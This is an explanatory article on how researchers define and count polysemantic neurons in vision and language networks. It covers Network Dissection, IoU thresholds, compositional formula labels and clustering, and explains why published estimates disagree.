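# How many neurons are polysemantic? The published estimates and why they disagree

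## What counts as a polysemantic neuron

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from its internal parts. Researchers in this field would like each neuron to stand for one thing, because they could then work out what a connection does by looking at the neurons on either end. Polysemantic neurons make this harder. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, their one connection is effectively 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

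Estimates of how common such neurons are differ widely, partly because the people who made them were counting different things.

### Neurons, activations and strongest inputs

A neural network processes its input in layers. In the layers that matter here, the calculation is

m = φ(Wh + b)

where h is the list of numbers entering the layer, W and b are weights and offsets that the network learned in training, and φ is a nonlinear function, for example one that turns every negative number into zero. Each entry in the resulting list m is a neuron. In a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across a picture, a neuron is one channel, meaning the output of one filter at every position.

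Some writers call any number inside a network a "neuron". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the word only for the direct outputs of the nonlinearity φ, because φ acts on each entry separately, which makes the individual entries special. Where a network only multiplies and adds, one could rotate the coordinates and adjust the neighbouring weights to get the same behaviour, so there is no reason to expect any one coordinate to mean something by itself.

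A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. In a language model, a neuron has one activation for each token (a word or piece of a word), and in an image model it has one for each region of the image. A neuron fires when its activation is high. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run a large collection of texts or images through the network and look at the neuron's strongest inputs, which are the examples that produce the highest activations.

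Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these share some subtle feature, such as a curve or a shine, they used feature visualisation, which generates an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. This produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle common element. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) are slightly more cautious in *Softmax Linear Units*, a study of language-model neurons by the AI company Anthropic. They could not totally rule out some deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but they thought it simpler to suppose that the network had grouped unrelated things together.

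The language example comes from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect compounds such as "prime factors" or "social security", and found many that separated a compound almost perfectly from other word pairs sharing one of its words. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model, for example, fires for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Across 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest inputs were the letters "he" inside German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 would probably have labeled it a detector for a piece of German spelling.

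### Monosemantic, polysemantic and faceted

A monosemantic neuron responds to one coherent concept, and a polysemantic neuron responds to two or more unrelated concepts. Gurnee and colleagues also give a strict definition of a monosemantic neuron, under which it activates if and only if a certain feature is present. A feature here is a property of the input that most people would recognise.

Showing that a neuron is monosemantic is harder than showing that it is polysemantic, because it requires ruling out a second unrelated concept on every input the neuron might receive. Gurnee and colleagues found a Pythia neuron that fires on French text. They looked beyond its strongest inputs, comparing its activations on French and non-French text token by token. They also fixed it at zero and found that the model's predictions got worse on French but hardly changed elsewhere. They still call it extremely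 difficult to prove such a neuron monosemantic, since that would require defining what counts as French (the neuron also fires on French names in other languages) and then searching billions of tokens for a rare second concept that activates it. Olah and colleagues make the same concession about neurons that detect curves, for which they offer seven separate lines of evidence.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give a more formal definition. A neuron is polysemantic if there are two distinct concepts, each with its own set of inputs, such that

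- the neuron's activation is large on both sets, and
- intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour associated with both concepts.

A rater who looks only at a neuron's strongest inputs tests the first condition but not the second. The definition also requires "distinct" concepts, where most writers say "unrelated", and this difference can change the count. A knife and a fork are distinct, so under a literal reading, a neuron that fires for both would be polysemantic. Barez and colleagues probably don't intend this, since their surrounding discussion refers to concepts that appear unrelated to a human.

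Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron faceted if it activates for several different things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons. Their example of a polysemantic neuron is one that activates for dice and poetry. The distinction matters because a common way to look for polysemanticity is to sort the inputs that strongly activate a neuron into clusters of similar examples. A single clear cluster is evidence for one concept. Several clusters could mean either a faceted neuron or a polysemantic one, so someone has to decide whether the clusters share a meaning. Gurnee and colleagues say this part of the definition is currently subjective.

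Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic is subjective because it depends on how broadly a concept is defined. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for cats and for dogs. The neuron is monosemantic if mammals count as one concept and polysemantic if each species counts separately, even though its activations are the same in both cases.

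Published examples have the same problem. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, presents a neuron that fires for airplanes and airports as monosemantic and one that fires for donuts and carrots as polysemantic. One could about as reasonably call the second a food neuron and say that the first mixes a vehicle with a place. The paper notes that the line is sometimes unclear, because one higher-level concept can cover several narrower ones. With a broad enough concept, any neuron counts as monosemantic, even one that fires for cat faces and car fronts, since both are things one sees in a street. The judge therefore has to limit how broad a concept may be. Dravid and colleagues set a generous limit, telling their judge, the AI model GPT-5.4, to accept a shared texture or shape even if the objects differed or the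 common pattern was hard to name.

One can hand the decision to a formula. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) represents each of a neuron's example inputs as a vector standing for its content, splits the vectors into two groups with a standard clustering method, adds up the vectors in each group, and computes

polysemanticity = 1 − clarity(sum of group 1, sum of group 2)

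where clarity measures how well a set of vectors agrees. The further apart the two groups are in meaning, the higher the score. This makes the judgement repeatable, which is worth having, but the choice of granularity is still in there. It now depends on the model that produces the vectors, which may place cats close to dogs or far from them, and on the score above which one decides to call a neuron polysemantic. The clustering also returns two groups whatever it receives, so a neuron whose examples have nothing at all in common could get a high score too.

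A single neuron is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that seeing polysemantic neurons does not by itself show that superposition produced them.

### Four outcomes, usually two boxes

Examining a neuron on a given set of inputs can produce four possible results, but most forms for recording the result have only two options. The table shows which label each result would likely get under two common pairs of labels.

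| Outcome | "Interpretable" or "not interpretable" | "Monosemantic" or "polysemantic" |
|---|---|---|
| One concept | Interpretable | Monosemantic |
| Several unrelated concepts | Not interpretable if the explanation must be a single rule; interpretable if it may be a list | Polysemantic |
| No concept anyone can find | Not interpretable | Polysemantic, for want of another box |
| Never active | Not interpretable, or left out of the count | Polysemantic for want of another box, or left out of the count |

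The third row causes the most confusion. A rater may find no concept because the neuron responds to a jumble, or because it responds to something humans have trouble understanding. Elhage and colleagues raise the idea of "alien features", which would be the network's real units of meaning but difficult for humans to understand. Barez and colleagues allow for this by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that does not need a human name. The rater may also not have had the right idea yet. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of InceptionV1 neurons that turned out to respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse detail on the other, apparently to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Before they worked this out, an honest rater would have marked those neurons "not interpretable", even though the evidence does not support calling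 them polysemantic.

Whether a neuron belongs in the fourth row depends more on the inputs than on the neuron. A neuron that responds only to computer code will look dead on a collection of parliamentary speeches. If φ turns negative numbers into zero, an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero and is easy to spot. Many language models use smoother functions whose output is rarely exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose a level below which activity doesn't count. Ranking the inputs won't show that a neuron is inactive, because every ranking has a top 20, even when the differences between inputs are meaningless.

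The share of neurons that people rated "not interpretable" is not the share that are polysemantic, or even an upper limit on it. It can be too high because it includes neurons whose concept hasn't been discovered and neurons that were silent. It can also be too low. The cat-and-car neuron can be explained as "cat faces, car fronts or cat legs", so a study that accepts explanations containing "or" may count it as interpretable.

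A neuron rated interpretable can still be polysemantic. In the test that Elhage and colleagues used, a rater marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained "80% or more of the strongest firings". A neuron can therefore pass with up to a fifth of its strongest firings unexplained, and the test does not cover weaker firings. Elhage and colleagues initially expected some false positives, because the raters worked quickly and mostly did not see cases where the supposed pattern was present but the neuron did not fire. They were more pessimistic in a note added after publication. They wrote that a neuron's strongest inputs show only whether it is monosemantic when it activates strongly, and that further experiments had made them doubt that this is a good guide to the rest of its behaviour.

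Matching neurons to labelled concepts carries a similar risk. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that scored very well as a detector of scientific paper titles on a balanced set of examples. When they counted its raw activations, paper titles accounted for less than half, and the rest were section titles. This is a mild case because the two kinds of title are clearly related, and one might call the neuron faceted or say that its concept is titles in general. But the score would have been just as high if the other activations had come from something unrelated that was rare enough to be missing from the test set.

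### What to ask of a published share

Given all this, a percentage of polysemantic or interpretable neurons means little without the answers to four questions.

1. Which neurons did the researchers sample? Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that matched features they had chosen in advance, which is a good way to find clear examples and can't yield a share of all neurons. Depth matters too: their neurons for unrelated phrases were mostly in early layers, and their apparently dedicated ones mostly in the middle.
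2. On which inputs did they observe them? A second meaning that never occurs in the collection will not show up, however careful the rater.
3. Who or what did the judging? It may be a person, a language model or a formula. Even among the raters in *Softmax Linear Units*, who were some of its authors and worked without knowing which model a neuron came from, one seems to have held a higher bar than the others and been less willing to ignore small activations.
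4. What was the cut-off? This includes how many examples the judge saw as well as how many of them the explanation had to cover. Dravid and colleagues found that fewer neurons passed as monosemantic when they showed the judge more images.

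## Network Dissection: matching vision neurons to labelled concepts

Network Dissection evaluates neurons in image networks using a set of labelled pictures and a formula instead of a human rater. It tests every neuron in a layer against more than a thousand visual concepts and counts the neurons that match at least one.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) set out the method. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) described it at greater length, with more networks and checks. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) revised the method and applied it to VGG-16, an image classifier. All three papers call neurons "units" and study convolutional networks that are now old.

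### How a neuron gets its label

Network Dissection treats each neuron as if it were meant to outline one kind of thing in a picture, and scores how well it does so.

1. Start with pictures in which the location of each concept is known. Bau and colleagues built such a collection, called Broden, by merging five existing datasets. In the slides for their conference talk, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) put its size at 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover a whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".
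2. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position. Then find the level T that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions: P(activation > T) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge the neuron's map of activations to the size of the picture and mark every pixel where the activation reaches T. The marked pixels form the neuron's mask, M.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels L that have a given concept's label. The score is the intersection over union, summed over images: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|. The sums include only images with labels of the same category as the concept, so a texture competes only on images with texture labels.
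5. Repeat this for every concept. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's label, and the neuron counts as a detector for it if the IoU is above 0.04.

The concepts differ a lot in how common they are:

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts of objects | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
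| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

(The rows add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words appear in more than one category.)

The enlargement in step 3 reduces precision somewhat. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a neuron has 14 × 14 activations for a 224 × 224-pixel picture, so each activation stands for a square 16 pixels wide. These activations are too coarse to match the outline of a distant bird, however reliably the neuron responds to birds.

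In 2020, Bau and colleagues raised the activation cut-off from the top 0.5% to the top 1% and replaced the hand-made labels with the output of a segmentation network, a model trained to label every pixel. This let them test 1,825 concepts on any image. The segmentation network itself makes mistakes, and its average IoU was 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts.

### Neurons matched and concepts matched

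This procedure gives both the number of neurons that match some concept and the number of different concepts among their labels, which the papers call "unique detectors". Bau and colleagues use the second count to compare networks because they want to know how varied the concepts detected in a layer are. The share of neurons that match a concept has to be calculated from the first count.

The table lists them separately. The figures for objects alone come from *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a short 2017 paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba. The group's laboratory, MIT CSAIL, also put its results for each network online, under titles that give the count, such as *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by object, and Places (in versions with 205 and 365 categories) is sorted by type of scene. An iteration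 is one training step, on 256 images.

| Network and layer | Concepts allowed | Neurons matched | Different concepts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet, conv5 | Objects | 49 of 256 (19%) | 21 | Zhou and colleagues |
| AlexNet, Places, conv5 | Objects | 81 of 256 (32%) | 40 | Zhou and colleagues |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet, last convolutional layer | Objects | 858 of 2,048 (42%) | 75 | Zhou and colleagues |
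| ResNet-152, Places, last convolutional layer | Objects | 774 of 2,048 (38%) | 84 | Zhou and colleagues |
| AlexNet, Places205, conv3 | All | 101 of 384 (26%) | 38 | MIT CSAIL |
| AlexNet, Places205, conv5, 1.2 million iterations | All | 102 of 256 (40%) | 64 | MIT CSAIL |
| AlexNet, Places205, conv5, 2.4 million iterations | All | 99 of 256 (39%) | 61 | MIT CSAIL |
| AlexNet trained to predict sound from video frames, conv5 | All | 48 of 256 (19%) | 21 | MIT CSAIL |
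| AlexNet trained to predict camera motion, conv5 | All | 37 of 256 (14%) | 13 | MIT CSAIL |
| VGG-16, Places365, conv5_3 (2020 method) | All but scenes and textures | At least 93 of 512 (18%) | 93 | Bau and colleagues |

The VGG-16 figure is a lower limit. Bau and colleagues report that neurons in this layer match 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, or 93 concepts in total. Since each neuron gets only one label, at least 93 neurons must have matched. The true number is higher because several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", match more than one neuron.

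Counting neurons instead of concepts can reverse a comparison between networks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training on Places produces more object detectors than training on ImageNet. For ResNet-152, the Places network detects more concepts (84 against 75) but has fewer neurons matched to one (774 against 858). The ImageNet photographs include many dogs, and "dog" is the most frequent label in the networks trained on them.

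The gap between the number of matched neurons and the number of concepts is much wider very early in training. After 1,108 iterations, when AlexNet had seen about an eighth of its training pictures once, MIT CSAIL lists 166 of the 384 neurons in conv4 as matched. That is 43%, a higher share than in any row of the table, even though Bau and colleagues find that object and part detectors only begin to emerge at about 10,000 iterations. The 166 neurons cover just 20 concepts, and a long run of them are labelled "grass". These probably respond to something simple that is found in grass, like green or a fine texture. In conv5, MIT CSAIL counted 88 matched neurons and 29 concepts after 12,164 iterations. By 1.2 million iterations, the number of matched neurons had risen by only 14, while the number of concepts had more than doubled.

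The papers' rankings of networks also depend on how concepts are counted. Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first by number of different concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. When they divide that number by the number of neurons in the layer, VGG ranks first. They acknowledge that the raw count might favour large networks.

The kind of concept changes more predictably with depth. Colours and textures dominate the early layers of AlexNet, and objects and parts appear mostly towards the end. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has the most object concepts, while the number of part concepts peaks at 25 two layers earlier.

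### Whether people accept the labels

Bau and colleagues checked the labels on all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places205. For an earlier study, three people had viewed the inputs that activated each neuron most strongly and written short descriptions of the neuron. New raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether these descriptions were valid, and a neuron with a valid description counted as interpretable.

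For each interpretable neuron, raters then saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, along with either the human description or the Network Dissection label. They said whether the phrase described most of the regions, without knowing where it came from.

| Layer | Neurons people could interpret | Human description accepted | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
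| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels do fairly well in the last layer and badly in the first. Zhou and colleagues report that for object neurons in conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels and 90% of the human descriptions, compared with 39% and 96% for texture neurons in the same layer. Some disagreements are about how to describe the same thing. For one neuron in conv4, the automatic label was "crosswalk" and a person had written "horizontal lines".

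This check leaves out the 62 conv5 neurons that people could not interpret, so it can't measure how often Network Dissection confidently labels a neuron that responds to a mix of unrelated things. That error matters most for counting polysemantic neurons. The check also relies on the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly, a weakness that Elhage and colleagues later conceded in their own ratings of language-model neurons.

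The first column of figures may be the most useful here. People found 76% of the neurons in conv5 interpretable, whereas Network Dissection matched about 40% to labelled concepts in the same layer of a network with the same design and training pictures, though trained for longer. In conv3, the shares are 64% and 26%. Using people instead of Network Dissection to judge similar neurons therefore raises the share by a factor of about two.

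Part of the gap comes from the cut-off. If raters accepted 71% of the labels across all 194 interpretable neurons in conv5, they accepted labels for about 138 neurons. Only 100 or so neurons pass the 0.04 IoU cut-off, so raters would have accepted a fair number of labels that fell below it.

### The rotation experiment

If random combinations of neurons matched concepts as often as individual neurons do, finding a match would teach us little about individual neurons. Bau and colleagues note that an earlier paper had made a similar claim, that individual neurons in high layers are no easier to interpret than random combinations of them.

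They tested the claim on the 256 neurons of AlexNet's conv5 layer. At each position in an image, these neurons output 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The researchers rotated this space at random, so that every new axis was a weighted mixture of all the old ones, and ran Network Dissection on the new axes. A rotation loses no information because it can be reversed exactly. If concepts were spread equally across all directions, the new axes should have matched about as many concepts as the original neurons did.

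The fully rotated representation matched 80% fewer different concepts. Smaller rotations reduced the count less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation 10 times on networks trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, and the count dropped in both.

Network Dissection also tested whether the rotated layer was still usable, by freezing the lower layers of an AlexNet and retraining its top layers from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. A network can thus work about equally well whether or not its neurons match concepts.

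This is good evidence that neurons are special directions, which is expected because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. But neurons can match far more concepts than random mixtures do and still mostly be polysemantic.

MIT CSAIL found that some random mixtures also passed the 0.04 rule. In conv4, 49 of 384 fully rotated directions (13%) passed, covering 17 concepts, and many of these directions matched the texture "grid". A direction can therefore get a label without having any special role in the network.

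Zhou and colleagues also show mixtures that look convincing. The images that most strongly activated the best mixture for detecting heads seemed highly consistent, but the mixture's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron. A rater who saw only those images would have missed the difference.

### What an IoU of 0.04 requires

An IoU of 0.04 is a very low bar. Suppose that the neuron's mask covers an area m, the concept covers an area c, and they overlap in an area o. Then

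IoU = o / (m + c − o)

If the mask and the concept cover equal areas, the fraction of each that overlaps the other is 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). For an IoU of 0.04, this is 0.08 / 1.04, or about 7.7%. So a neuron can count as a lamp detector even if more than 92% of the area where it fires strongly contains no lamp and it misses more than 92% of the lamp pixels.

The matches that Bau and colleagues chose to show on the project's website are better than this, but still loose. One of the highest-scoring is a ResNet neuron matched to trains, with an IoU of 0.293. If the neuron's active region and the labelled trains cover equal areas, the overlap is about 45% of each area.

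The areas are often unequal, however, and this changes how demanding the rule is. The overlap can never be larger than the smaller of the two areas, so even a perfect detector has

IoU ≤ (smaller area) / (larger area)

The mask always covers about 0.5% of the pixels. The next table works out what this implies for concepts of different sizes.

| Share of pixels with the concept | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
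|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | Impossible |
| 0.05% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 23% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 9.1% | 0.055 | 74% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | Impossible |

(This assumes that the mask covers exactly 0.5% of the pixels in the sum. The real share varies somewhat, because the sum for most categories leaves out many of the images.)

The rule is therefore lenient for small and medium-sized concepts and very strict for large ones. For example, every pixel in Broden has exactly one of 11 colour names, so the average colour covers 9.1% of the pixels. A neuron whose strongest activations all fell on an average colour would score 0.055 and barely pass. Even such a neuron would fail if its colour covered more than an eighth of the pixels. This may partly explain why the automatic labels did so badly in conv1, where people described 36 of the 57 interpretable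 neurons as colour neurons.

The activation cut-off matters for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues tried values from 0.25% to 4%. With a looser cut-off, more neurons got general labels such as colours and textures, while with a tighter one the method found fewer objects. In their example, a neuron for paintings and a neuron for horses both had "brown" as their best label once the cut-off was loose enough. They take this as a reason to keep the cut-off tight, so that the more specific concept shows up.

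Some of this is arithmetic, since a bigger mask raises the highest possible IoU for a big concept. But the example also shows that the label depends on which part of the activation range one examines. The horse neuron responds to horses when it fires hardest and to brown things in general when it fires moderately. It is debatable whether that makes the neuron polysemantic, since many horses are brown.

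The move to a 1% cut-off in 2020 doubled the largest share of pixels a colour can cover and still match a neuron, from 12.5% to 25%. That may have helped VGG-16's neurons match 8 of the 11 colours, whereas the website mentions only one for AlexNet's conv5. The network and the images also changed, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the cut-off.

Bau and colleagues answer the complaint about the 0.04 threshold by saying that other thresholds change the number of detectors in every network but leave the order of the networks stable. This is a good answer for their purpose, which was to learn which networks and training methods give more interpretable layers. It doesn't help anyone who wants to know the share of neurons that are detectors, which by Bau and colleagues' own account changes with the threshold.

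The individual scores suggest how much the count might change with the threshold. In AlexNet's conv5 after 2.4 million iterations, MIT CSAIL lists six neurons for "tree", none with an IoU above 0.06, and five for "grass", with IoUs from 0.06 to 0.13. Raising the threshold to 0.08 would remove all six tree neurons and three of the five grass neurons. If a neuron's active region and the labelled region had equal areas, an IoU of 0.08 would require only about 15% of each to overlap.

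There are reasons to set a low threshold. The coarse grid of activations limits how well any neuron can outline an object, and Zhou and colleagues add that the enlarged maps may be off by a few pixels. A neuron can also detect an object without outlining it, for instance by responding only to an airplane's tail.

A neuron with a low IoU can still be a useful classifier. Unit 150 in VGG-16 has an IoU of 0.09 with "airplane". Using only whether its highest activation passed a fixed level, the researchers could distinguish airplanes from other objects in ImageNet photographs with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. That accuracy still allows the neuron to fire on many other things, as later work found that such "object detectors" often do.

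### What a match leaves open

Network Dissection matches a neuron to the listed concept that overlaps most with the neuron's strongest activations, but the neuron may also respond to other things. Bau and colleagues say that a neuron may pass the threshold for several concepts, in which case they keep only the top one. They would label a neuron that fired for both lamps and bicycles as a detector of just one of them.

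Network Dissection gives two examples from GoogLeNet. Unit 225 in one layer fires on horses and dogs, and unit 759 in the same layer fires on jets and white ellipsoids. The paper calls these generalisations of a concept. That is fair for horses and dogs if four-legged animals count as one concept, but less convincing for jets and ellipsoids, although a white fuselage is roughly an ellipsoid. The project's website lists unit 759 as an airplane detector with an IoU of 0.144, well above the threshold. Later researchers allowed labels to be logical combinations such as "A or B", which would describe a neuron like unit 759 more accurately.

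The 2020 paper adds evidence that the neurons affect the network's output. Bau and colleagues switched neurons off by setting them to zero, then measured how well VGG-16 could still recognise each type of scene. For ski resorts, the four most important neurons were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Switching off those four reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Switching off the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but accuracy over all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

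This makes it unlikely that the snow label is a coincidence, and it partly meets the intervention test in Barez and colleagues' definition. But the researchers did not look for a second concept, so a snow neuron that also served some unrelated purpose would have given the same result for ski resorts. They also found that the neurons with the best matches tend to be important for many types of scene. One would expect this even of neurons with a single meaning, because snow, trees and houses are all common.

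The list of concepts can cause the opposite error, because a neuron that responds to exactly one thing will still fail to match if Broden has no label for it. Zhou and colleagues mention "the corner of a room" as a concept that is hard to name and absent from the dataset. They also describe a neuron that detects something narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and so gets a low IoU with "chair". If a neuron's mask exactly covered one kind of chair that made up 3% of all chair pixels, its IoU with "chair" would be 0.03 and it would count as unmatched.

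The share of neurons that match a concept can therefore overestimate or underestimate the share that are monosemantic. The roughly 60% of conv5 neurons that match no concept can't all be assumed to be polysemantic, particularly since people could interpret 76% of that layer.

### When every neuron gets a label

Newer methods don't need a fixed set of labelled pixels. CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng published in 2022, uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a piece of text fits a picture. The researcher supplies unlabelled pictures and a long list of words. CLIP scores every word against every picture, and the method labels each neuron with the word whose scores best follow the neuron's activations across the pictures.

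This largely solves the problem of missing labels, because anyone can add "the corner of a room" to the list without marking it in thousands of images. But some word always fits best, so the method labels 100% of neurons by construction. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts would get "cat", "car", or a word that CLIP places between them.

Without a minimum score, such a method would also label all 256 random mixtures in the rotation experiment, so the share of neurons it labels is informative only if a minimum is set. Choosing that minimum raises the same problem as the 0.04 rule, but it is harder here because a CLIP score depends on the word list and on CLIP itself, while an IoU has a fixed meaning in terms of pixels.

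## Vision neurons that match several concepts

Network Dissection keeps only each neuron's best-matching concept, which hides any others. Other methods allow several concepts per neuron, either by writing the neuron's label as a logical formula or by clustering the inputs that activate it most. The clearest figure comes from a manual inspection of 128 neurons, 31% of which were polysemantic.

### Labels that are formulas

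Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Network Dissection's scoring but allowed labels to join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They combined the concepts' labelled regions pixel by pixel according to the formula, then computed the IoU between the resulting region and the neuron's mask.

They applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The test images were scene photographs labelled with 1,105 of Broden's concepts. Each mask again covered the top 0.5% of activations.

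There are far too many formulas to try them all. Joining just three concepts by AND, OR or AND NOT already gives about 12 billion, though some of these are equivalent. Mu and Andreas therefore used a beam search, which follows only the most promising formulas:

1. Score every single concept and keep the 10 best.
2. Join each of these 10 to further concepts and score the results.
3. Keep the 10 best new formulas, and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

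Beam search can miss the best formula, for instance if that formula begins with a concept that ranked eleventh. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) also objects that beam search does not establish whether a better formula exists.

The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099, or 68% higher, with formulas of up to 10 concepts. Longer formulas added little. If the mask and the formula's region cover equal areas, their overlap is about 11% of each area at the first score and 18% at the second. Even a formula of ten concepts therefore leaves most of a typical neuron's strong activity unexplained. Mu and Andreas suggest that the rest could be noise, errors by the neuron, or concepts missing from Broden.

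The formulas do improve some labels. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula raises the IoU to 0.17. It includes pitches, baseball fields, and volleyball, tennis and badminton courts, and it excludes football fields. "Sports field" is clearly a better description of the unit than "bullring".

Longer formulas also distinguish neurons that share a single-concept label. With single concepts, 15 neurons were labelled "pool table", and only 42% of labels belonged to just one neuron. With three concepts, that share rose to 97%. Mu and Andreas read this as a sign of specialisation. The rise may be partly due to the number of possible formulas, since there are billions and two neurons with slightly different activations will rarely get the same one.

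### The 128 neurons that Mu and Andreas inspected

A formula with several ORs could describe one broad concept or several unrelated ones. To find out which was more common, Mu and Andreas looked at a random sample of 128 neurons and their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination and called the other 40 polysemantic, meaning that these neurons fired "for at least some unrelated concepts".

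| What the neuron responds to | Neurons | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts related in meaning, such as kinds of tower | 50 | 39% |
| Concepts that look alike but have no obvious common meaning | 28 | 22% |
| A narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue | 10 | 8% |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | 31% |

One neuron in the second row has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The three concepts have little to do with each other, but Mu and Andreas identified the neuron as a detector of vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.

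The sampling error on the 31% is about 7 percentage points either way, but the choice of what to count as one concept matters more. If Mu and Andreas had required the concepts to be related in meaning, the 28 neurons in the second row would have counted as polysemantic along with the 40 in the last row, raising the share to 53%.

Their rule for the last row is strict in a different way, because a single stray concept among ten could be enough to make a neuron polysemantic. How likely is the search to add a stray concept? Suppose that a formula's region and the mask overlap in an area I and together cover an area U. Adding "OR C" brings in a new region, of which an area i lies under the mask and an area e lies outside it. The new score is

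IoU = (I + i) / (U + e)

This is higher than I / U when i / e is greater than I / U. So at an IoU of 0.059, adding a concept improves the score if at least 5.6% of its new area lies under the mask.

This requirement is stricter than it sounds because the mask covers only 0.5% of all pixels. An unrelated concept would have about 0.5% of its area inside the mask by chance, so an added concept must have roughly 11 times that share. At an IoU of 0.099, it must have 18 times that share. Most concepts in a formula are therefore probably related to the neuron, although a search over 1,105 concepts will let in a few rare ones by chance.

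### Does a longer formula describe the neuron better?

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, object that IoU rewards longer formulas by design. In each of the four networks they tested, three-concept formulas had a higher IoU than single labels for at least 99.8% of neurons.

They propose a different score:

Detection Accuracy = (images where the mask overlaps the concept) / (images that contain the concept)

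This score measures how consistently the neuron responds to the concept, regardless of how much of the concept the mask covers. The single label scored higher than the three-concept formula for 56% of neurons in ResNet-18, 54% in ResNet-50, 56% in DenseNet-161 and 38% in AlexNet.

Makinwa and colleagues then reran the search on ResNet-18, lengthening a formula only while that improved its Detection Accuracy. Of the 512 neurons, 245 kept a single concept. They checked these by hand and found that for 179 of them (35% of the layer), the single concept summed up what the longer formula had listed. If they are right, a long formula often describes one concept in a roundabout way.

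Detection Accuracy is a poor test for polysemanticity, however, because it ignores anything the neuron fires on outside the concept being scored. A neuron that fired on every cat and every car would get a perfect score for "cat". Adding a second concept to the formula lowers the score if the neuron fires on it less reliably. Suppose a neuron fires on 80% of cats and 40% of cars, and that the two are equally common and never appear together. "Cat OR car" would score 60%, so the search would stop at "cat". A short formula is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is monosemantic, and the count of 179 neurons depends on the manual inspection.

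### How the cut decides the number of clusters

Clustering does not require labelled pixels. A model such as CLIP converts the image patches that activate a neuron most strongly into vectors, and researchers then count the groups of similar vectors. They must choose how far apart two groups have to be to count as separate.

Suppose the 20 image patches that activate a neuron most strongly show 8 cats, 6 dogs and 6 cars. Let the distance between two patches be 0.1 if they show the same kind of thing, 0.3 for a cat and a dog, and 0.7 for a car and either animal. (These numbers are made up.) We merge groups whose distance from each other is below a chosen cutoff.

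| Cut | Clusters | What one would conclude |
|---|---|---|
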